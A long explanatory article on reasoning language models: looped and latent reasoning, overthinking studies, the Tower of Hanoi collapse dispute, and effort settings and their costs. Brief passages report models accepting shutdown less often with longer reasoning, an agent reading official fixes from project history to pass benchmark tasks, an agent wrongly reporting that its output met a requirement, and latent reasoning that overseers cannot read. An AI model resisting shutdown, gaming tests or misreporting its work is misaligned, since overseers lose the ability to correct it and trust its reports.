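| 1 | 52 | 65.1% | 18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 76 | 70.9% | 26 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 100 | 72.1% | 28 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 124 | 72.4% | 29 | 0.67 |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and by the fourth the first model has almost stopped improving. This may be partly because training included fewer examples with many loops. In smaller experiments, a model trained at a single loop count did best at that count and got worse with fewer or more loops. So the point where accuracy stops rising depends on the training as well as the task. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters that remained stable at 9 loops. For the same training compute, up to five loops gave a lower loss.

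Looping also needs more memory if the model stores a separate key-value cache for each loop. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Koi-4B's cache grows from 3.0 gigabytes with one loop to 7.5 with four. Letting each loop overwrite the same cache keeps it at 3.0 gigabytes and lowers the score on any test by at most three points.

### Loops compared with tokens

Koi-4B allows a rough comparison of latent and written reasoning in the same model. With two loops instead of one, each token takes 1.36 times as long to generate, but the model writes 22% fewer tokens, so an answer takes only about 6% longer. Counted in layers, it takes about 14% more computation. The model scored 26 with two loops and 18 with one. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would do with one loop if it had been trained that way throughout, although with one loop it did match Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model of the same size.

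The advantage is smaller against other kinds of models. With four loops, Koi-4B does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 9 or 10 billion parameters, and it beats Qwen3.5-9B. But Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, scores 26, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion, scores higher than Koi-4B at any loop count. Those two models need six to nine times as many parameters in memory. Looping therefore makes most sense on a laptop or phone, where memory is scarce, and less in a data center, where a large mixture-of-experts model can do better with less arithmetic per token.

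Published looped models are still small compared with the leading reasoning models. One of the largest is Nvidia's mixture-of-experts version of the same design, with 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active per token. Four loops raised its average on the ten tests from 66.1% to 70.8%, and the second loop provided 87% of that gain. A version without loops scored 65.0%. Nvidia had not trained this model to write long chains of thought, so these results don't show how much loops would add to a strong reasoning model.

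### Small recursive models for puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, attempt Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles by repeatedly refining a hidden state and a draft answer. Both are far smaller than ordinary language models. HRM's designers attributed its success to two linked networks, one updating slowly and the other quickly, an arrangement inspired by the brain.

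ARC Prize later replaced HRM's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found little difference in the score. Repeated refinement of the answer and training on the test puzzles' own demonstrations mattered much more. TRM then did better than HRM with a single small network. On ARC, both models are also examples of test-time training, because they learn a separate code for each test puzzle and cannot solve a new puzzle without further training. Both also vote over transformed versions of each puzzle. Engdahl and colleagues cite costs of $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

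BDH-CQ, which Engdahl and colleagues at the company Pathway presented in August 2026, does without this training. The 150-million-parameter model reads the demonstrations one at a time and stores what it needs in a memory S. It then updates a workspace H repeatedly,

H(r+1) = F(H(r), S),

and converts only the final H into an answer. Its parameters stay fixed. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost, after a price cut. The much larger models that nearly solve this benchmark are still far more accurate, so BDH-CQ's contribution is its price.

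Engdahl and colleagues also trained it with different amounts of latent computation, so that users can choose an effort level:

| Latent effort | Score | Cost relative to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 21% | 78% |
| Medium | 27% | 89% |
| High | 29.5% | 100% |

Going from low to medium adds 6 points and going from medium to high adds 2.5, though each step adds about the same cost. In a separate test of the deployed system, however, a minimum setting solved 111 puzzles at a third of the cost of the standard setting, which solved 118. That difference could be due to chance. The details of the architecture are secret, so it is hard to explain why the two tests differ.

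More demonstrations can help where BDH-CQ fails. After seeing examples with two to four bars, the model could sort up to five bars by length almost perfectly, but it got only 1 of 24 outputs right with eight. In a follow-up test, adding one eight-bar demonstration raised the number of correct eight-bar outputs from 0 to 13 of 24.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

A written chain of thought lets people monitor a model's reasoning, as OpenAI wanted to do with o1. Latent reasoning can't be read this way, and how much is hidden depends on the design. Koi-4B still writes a chain of thought, though it is a third shorter with four loops. Coconut leaves the early steps unwritten, and BDH-CQ outputs only the answer.

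Proponents reply that written reasoning was never a complete record. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may reach its answer by a different process from the one it writes down. They also show that hidden reasoning can be partly inspected, because they could switch Coconut to words after any number of continuous thoughts and see which next steps it favored. Engdahl and colleagues suggest that future systems could reason in hidden states and produce text when someone needs to verify the work.

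So far, the evidence for this reply comes from small models and simple tasks. In ProsQA, the researchers knew the whole network of statements and could compare Coconut's output with every valid path. Open-ended tasks have no such set of valid paths to check against, and a written explanation produced on request could be as incomplete as any other chain of thought.

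## 2025: longer reasoning, overthinking and the collapse dispute

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as its accuracy rose. Training also changed how the model reasoned, so this doesn't prove that a longer chain of thought causes a better answer. In 2025 researchers tested more directly whether it does. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because they made different comparisons.

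### Three comparisons

The simplest approach is to compare chains of different lengths across problems. Longer chains are usually less accurate in this comparison because harder problems take more work, which can hide a benefit from length. In the invented example below, a model answers an easy problem and a hard one 100 times each.

| | Short chains correct | Long chains correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
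| Hard problem | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long chains do better on each problem but worse overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard problem.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They drew 20 answers to each question from four open reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy on 90 problems from three mathematics contests when they chose the answer with the shortest reasoning chain, a random answer, or the answer with the longest chain.

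| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, the shortest chain's advantage over a random one was smaller, at 4 points for the Nemotron model and zero for R1-0528.

Even this comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. A model that starts with a good approach finishes early, while one that pursues a wrong approach has to backtrack. The wrong approach may then cause both the extra length and the error, in which case stopping the chain sooner wouldn't correct the answer.

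Chain length can still help to choose an answer. Hassid and colleagues ran several chains in parallel, stopped the rest once three had finished, and took a vote among those three. This beat ordinary majority voting at the same number of thinking tokens and took up to 33% less time.

Researchers have to make the same model reason for more or less time on the same problems to find out whether the length of reasoning itself matters. In *s1*, forcing a model to keep reasoning raised its score slightly, until the gains flattened. On some other tasks, more reasoning lowered the score.

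### Microsoft's study of eight kinds of task

Most of the early evidence for long reasoning came from mathematics. In March 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) tested four conventional models and five reasoning models on a wider range of problems. The table shows the best average score in each group.

| Task | Best conventional model | Best reasoning model |
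|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 78.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 47.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| Finding a meeting time under constraints | 50.5% | 88.5% |
| 3SAT (satisfying a set of logical clauses) | 25.4% | 96.1% |
| Shortest route through a set of points | 20.5% | 56.4% |
| Questions about a maze | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| Questions about positions on a map | 77.2% | 83.8% |

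Reasoning models led on every task, though by only 7 points on the map questions. On tasks with adjustable difficulty, the benefit shrank as the problems got harder. Using more tokens didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. An unusually long answer from a given model was sometimes a sign that the problem was hard for that model.

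Balachandran and colleagues also counted a conventional model as correct if any of five answers was right. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, close to the best reasoning model's average, and they concluded that a good verifier could close most of the gap. But each GPQA question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. 3SAT is a better test because lucky guesses are much rarer, and GPT-4o scored only 35.1% on it with five answers.

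### Tasks where more reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek on tasks they designed to make long reasoning fail. They found five kinds of failure.

| Task | What happened with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting two objects in a prompt full of irrelevant mathematics or code | Claude models became distracted. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with mathematical distractors. |
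| Trivial counting questions worded like a famous paradox | Models applied the paradox's complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractors hid the resemblance. |
| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Several models gave less weight to study hours and more to weak clues such as sleep and stress. |
| Logic puzzles with many linked clues | Models tested too many hypotheses and doubted correct deductions. |
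| Questions about being shut down | Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in 47% of answers, down from 60%. |

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, either with phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget or with OpenAI's effort settings. In the "natural" setup, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, a comparison like Hassid's. Only the controlled setup tests the effect of making a model reason for longer.

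The two setups sometimes gave different results. With five mathematical distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but asking it for more reasoning didn't produce this decline. Its long answers were therefore probably a symptom of confusion. Claude Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning in both setups, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning did harm. However, the instruction to think harder may also have suggested that a trivial question was difficult.

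The same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, so these failures are not typical of ordinary problems. In the grade-prediction task, giving the models 8 or 16 examples of real students largely corrected their reliance on weak clues.

### Training models to write less

If long chains contain wasted work, training may be able to remove it. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on three versions of the s1 dataset. Each question had several reasoning chains, and the versions used the shortest, the longest or one chosen at random. The models trained on the shortest chains reasoned for less time and scored higher. Those trained on the longest chains used more tokens with no significant gain in accuracy.

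Another method is to add a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens. On a hard problem, 4,000-token reasoning chains succeed 40% of the time and 12,000-token chains 55%. Their average rewards are 0.36 and 0.43, so training favors the longer chains. If the penalty is 0.03 points per 1,000 tokens, the average rewards become 0.28 and 0.19. Training then favors the shorter chains, even though their accuracy is 15 percentage points lower.

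The length penalty can have side effects with GRPO, the method used to train R1. When all the answers in a group are right, GRPO ranks them by length, and because it divides by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny penalty has a strong effect. This is useful on easy questions. But when all the answers are wrong, it trains the model to give shorter wrong answers on problems that may need more reasoning. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this.

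### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers on a line. In River Crossing, the player takes pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

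A program checked every move, and a solution with even one illegal move counted as wrong. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with the conventional model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

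The puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed varied greatly between puzzles. Models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Two other results seemed harder to explain. As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens until shortly before the collapse and then used fewer, although most were well below the token limit. Accuracy also hardly changed when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gives the exact sequence of moves, but the one for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still had to search.

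### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected within days that many of these failures came from the test itself. The most serious error was in River Crossing, where the test marked models wrong for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, even though these have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. The first version of this argument overestimated how many tokens the answers needed. The corrected figure of about 10 tokens per move puts a 12-disk solution at 41,000 tokens, within the token limit, and a 13-disk solution at 82,000, above it. An 8-disk solution needs only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. Lawsen later argued that models stop before reaching the limit, and one had written that it was stopping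 "to avoid making this too long".

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can write the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry out its 32,767 moves themselves.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the collapses happened at smaller sizes. They also pointed out that the models made illegal moves long before reaching any limit. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

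Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

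On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat. That version takes 197 crossings but is easy, since two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

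### The Tower of Hanoi arithmetic

The Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. If a model gets each move right with the same probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
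| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each additional disk roughly squares the chance of success. Accuracy therefore drops sharply as disks are added, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. The eight-disk result implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move, which predicts a 3% success rate with nine disks. At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail 43% of the time.

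Shojaee and colleagues replied that R1 also collapsed at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling. But the model can still make mistakes at that setting, and because each puzzle size has only one starting position, 25 runs without sampling amount to little more than one attempt.

Constant accuracy per move is still too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which suggests very few errors per move, but it often made a mistake within the first 50 moves with eight. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention add up over a long text until the model picks a wrong token. In their formula, when there are two main ways to go wrong, accuracy on a task of length c is

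1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. The table compares this with constant accuracy per move, with both set to 50% at 200 moves.

| Moves | Constant accuracy per move | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 71% | 94% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 16% |
| 800 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a collapse. To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli asked R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and supplied a rule for every move. Accuracy still fell as c grew, and the formula fitted the results well. The models didn't need to find a strategy, so the fall probably came from errors in carrying out the one they were given.

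The two formulas don't explain everything Apple found. Both predict the same number of correct moves before the first error whether the puzzle has 10 disks or 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The formulas also don't explain why models used fewer thinking tokens near the limit.

### Decay on simpler tasks

In September 2026, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the decline on four simpler tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. They tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 500 items at a time. Success fell roughly exponentially with the number of items n, following

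p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) · exp(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the success rate on very small problems, and p_∞ is the floor it falls to on very large ones. The floor is above zero on yes-or-no tasks because guesses are sometimes right. The scale ν measures how large problems can get before the success rate drops substantially. For addition, ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. With 100 numbers to add, the smallest model had lost 98% of its initial advantage over the floor, and the largest had lost 24%.

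Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle longer problems, but with diminishing returns. Larger models didn't use noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. These results come from one family of distilled models, and Laber and colleagues note that other studies have found different curves. Even if accuracy declines gradually as the number of steps grows, the drop would look abrupt in the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk doubles the number of steps.

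Inference compute can offset this kind of error if the system checks each step. *LEAD* (2026) describes a setup in which the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. Suppose each move is right 99% of the time and the system takes a majority vote of three samples for each move. If their errors are independent, the error per move falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of solving a 10-disk puzzle rises from 0.003% to 74%. Sampling the complete solution three times would hardly help, because all three samples would almost certainly contain an error.

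### Newer models and programs

Newer models can solve larger puzzles without tools, but they also fail eventually. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing, where the models Apple tested had failed early. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on Checker Jumping, but every model eventually failed. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results don't show where the limit is in late 2026.

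Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden failures as evidence of brittle pattern matching, because they expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also use the formula p^(2ⁿ − 1), which predicts a sudden fall for a model that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake.

A model that can write and run code avoids the problem, because the computer carries out the steps. Writing out the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution would take about 330,000 tokens, but a short recursive program prints it without errors. River Crossing with five pairs has at most 2,048 arrangements of the people and the boat, so a program can search them all almost instantly. The same search with six pairs and a three-person boat would show that the puzzle has no solution.

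Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence about how reliably a model carries out long procedures in text. They are much weaker evidence about what an agent with a computer can do, because the agent only has to write the program correctly.

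## 2025 and 2026: reasoning-effort settings

Users of the first reasoning models had little control over the length of the chain of thought. During 2025 and 2026, developers made this length a setting that users choose before the model starts work.

### From token budgets to named levels

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let developers set a thinking budget, the largest number of tokens the model could spend on reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed in April with budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. A budget limits the cost, but the developer has to guess how many tokens a problem needs. OpenAI instead offered named levels of reasoning effort, at first low, medium and high.

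When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to free ChatGPT users from having to choose a reasoning level. A router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how difficult the message seemed and whether it included phrases such as "think hard about this". Developers who called GPT-5 from their own software still chose a level.

Named levels have since become standard, and there are more of them. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes GPT-5.6, which appeared in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six settings. The top setting, Ultra, also adds subagents. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its newest models: low, medium, high, extra high and max. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same five for GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Terra can also run with no reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash lacks an extra-high level and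 treats requests for it as high, according to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business data.

Upgrading to a new model can change the amount of reasoning even if the request stays the same. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, whereas earlier OpenAI models default to medium. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium. The same level can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models, since Anthropic recalibrated the levels between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic describes effort as a signal that also affects tool calls and the text of the answer, while a separate setting puts a hard limit on output tokens.

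### How one model learns several levels

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the software writes the effort level into the prompt as text, so changing it between requests normally makes the server reprocess the earlier conversation. The newest Claude and GPT models avoid this by accepting a new level partway through a conversation.

Developers have to train the model to respond to that text. One method is to make the length penalty in reinforcement learning depend on the effort level e:

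reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ(e) · (thousands of tokens).

In the earlier example of a length penalty, a λ of 0.01 favored long chains and a λ of 0.03 favored short ones. A developer can therefore train one model to produce both lengths by setting λ to 0.03 when the prompt specifies low effort and 0.01 when it specifies high effort.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how developers trained several open-weight models to follow effort settings. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token. Kimi K3's training penalized trajectories that exceeded a token budget for the problem, and on agent tasks the budget also covered the text of tool calls. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI trained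 gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its system prompt.

Qwen3 learned to switch reasoning on and off by training on some examples with a chain of thought and others with an empty reasoning section followed by a direct answer. Its software can also enforce a token budget by interrupting the reasoning, much as budget forcing did in *s1*.

These rewards are averages over many problems, so training doesn't ensure that a higher effort level does at least as well as a lower one on each problem. A small penalty also does little to train the model to stop early on easy problems. With λ at 0.001, 5,000 unnecessary tokens lower the reward by only 0.005 points.

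### What higher effort bought

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond consist of single questions, with ten attempts per problem on AIME and four on GPQA. The other two benchmarks consist of agent tasks. The study used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents carry out in a command line, and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to existing software. Each agent ran once per task at each effort level. The table gives some of the accuracies. Its last column shows results at extra high effort for the GPT models and max effort for Inkling.

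| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

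More effort usually helped, and the step from none to low was often the largest. Inkling did best on Terminal-Bench with reasoning off.

Models sometimes failed tasks at a higher level that they had solved at a lower one, which these averages don't show. When Sol went from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest.

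Such losses could be due to chance rather than harm from extra reasoning. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either level, one run at each will show a loss a quarter of the time and a gain equally often. Twenty-six such tasks would produce 13 changes on average, as many as Sol had. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs per level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. They still found losses between every pair of adjacent levels, but at rates comparable to chance. A single run at high effort may therefore fail a task that a run at low effort would have solved, but there is little evidence that high effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

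### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues compared spending only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so higher effort could not improve the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Much of the increase came from input tokens, because the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and each call reprocessed the growing transcript.

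For the same reason, turning reasoning off can cost more. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Some of the extra work was checking, a form of the overthinking seen in earlier reasoning models. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. An agent's own checks can miss what the benchmark tests. In one high-effort run, Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checker rejected it. The low-effort run passed.

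Higher effort also led agents to look up existing answers more often. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the project's history could contain the official fix, and Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access. Sol had scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at extra high, but it scored 59.1% at both settings in the corrected environment. Its whole gain from higher effort may therefore have come from finding the answers, though 44 tasks are too few to be sure. DeepSeek V4 Flash still improved in the corrected environment, from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at max.

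### Starting low and escalating

Since the right reasoning level depends on the task, Sun and colleagues first asked the models to choose a level based on the task description. This had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. They had more success running the task at the lowest level, checking the result, and making a fresh attempt at the highest level only if the check failed.

Suppose the low level solves a share p of tasks, and the high level solves a share q of those that remain. Then

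success = p + (1 − p) · q,

cost = c_low + (1 − p) · c_high.

In the example below, p is 60%, q is 40%, and low and high effort cost $0.25 and $1.00 per task. A single high-effort run solves 90% of the tasks that low effort solves and 40% of the others, for 70% overall.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 60% | $0.25 |
| Always high | 70% | $1.00 |
| Low, then high after a failed check | 76% | $0.65 |
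| The same, but the check accepts half of the wrong answers | 68% | $0.45 |

Escalation is cheaper than always using high effort if p exceeds c_low/c_high, which is 25% here. In practice p has to be higher, because tasks that need a second attempt tend to be harder and cost more than average. If wrong answers pass the check, they never get a second attempt, and escalation solves fewer tasks than high effort alone, as the last row shows.

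Sun and colleagues calculated this rule's results from their recorded runs, using the benchmarks' own graders as the check. Escalation matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. But it raised the cost for four of the eight models on that benchmark, by as much as 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

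The comparison favors escalation, because it gets two attempts and the fixed level gets one. The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer test, in which every policy makes a second attempt if the first fails:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% at $0.03 | 57.1% at $0.31 | 70.6% at $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% at $1.69 | 76.8% at $3.80 | 79.9% at $6.04 |
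| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% at $3.81 | 59.0% at $10.99 | 64.2% at $17.61 |

"High" here means the extra-high effort setting. Two high-effort attempts solve the most tasks. For Sol, escalation comes within about three points of that result at 63% of the cost. The gap is much wider for Luna, which almost never succeeds at low effort.

Good tests provide a reliable check for some software. For the AIME problems in this study, the check was the answer key, which a user with a real question doesn't have.

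### Where effort matters a great deal

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, found much larger gains on laboratory work. An agent measures a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. For each property, it reports a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the hardest tasks, the simulator lacks some of the real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, so a close fit can still give wrong values. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 38 such tasks:

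| Effort | Ranges containing the true value | Median output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (default) | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| High | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Extra high | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Max | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |

The main measure was a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the true value, on a logarithmic scale. The penalty was 23 times smaller at max effort than at the default, which confirmed a prediction Weston and colleagues had preregistered. Opus identified the missing physics in 35% of runs at the default and 93% at max. The share of correct ranges dipped slightly at max, mostly because some runs reached the study's limit on input tokens and never submitted an answer. Doubling the limit for those runs raised the share to 99%.

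Other models gained less. Claude Fable 5.2 already scored 99% at its default and did not improve at max, where 60 of its 66 runs hit the input limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models showed no detectable improvement in the penalty at their highest settings. Long reasoning helped only models that could use it to find the flaw. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, nearly as many as Opus at max, but only 38% of its ranges contained the true value.

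Escalation would be hard to apply here because the user wouldn't know that the default attempt had failed. A narrow range around a wrong value looks much like one around the right value.

Higher effort can help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model sees seven images from inside a simulated apparatus and has to work out which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on 200 questions from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may use more details of the images, which lowers its accuracy if it misreads them.

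On *Argo-Bench*, each increase in effort raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models, and going from high to extra high added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Some other models' scores fell by less than two points, within the margin of error, possibly because longer reasoning fills the context window sooner. All 65 runs that ran out of context came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had the shortest window.

### Ranking stocks

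Stock picks can't be checked quickly, and luck has a large effect on the result. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten and held each position for five days. The study compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning, except for Gemini, which was set to minimal reasoning instead of none because its controls can't guarantee that reasoning is off. Each model received three kinds of input: price data, news, and news with the company names removed.

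None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect is zero. DeepSeek's estimated gain with price data was 0.06% a day, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.07% to a gain of 0.20%. Either end would make a very large difference over a year.

One result did point to harm from low effort, which reduced DeepSeek's returns on the masked news by 0.09% a day when Chen and Wang repeated the test three times on 48 of the days. But over the full year, the estimated effect was slightly positive, so the harm may be specific to those days.

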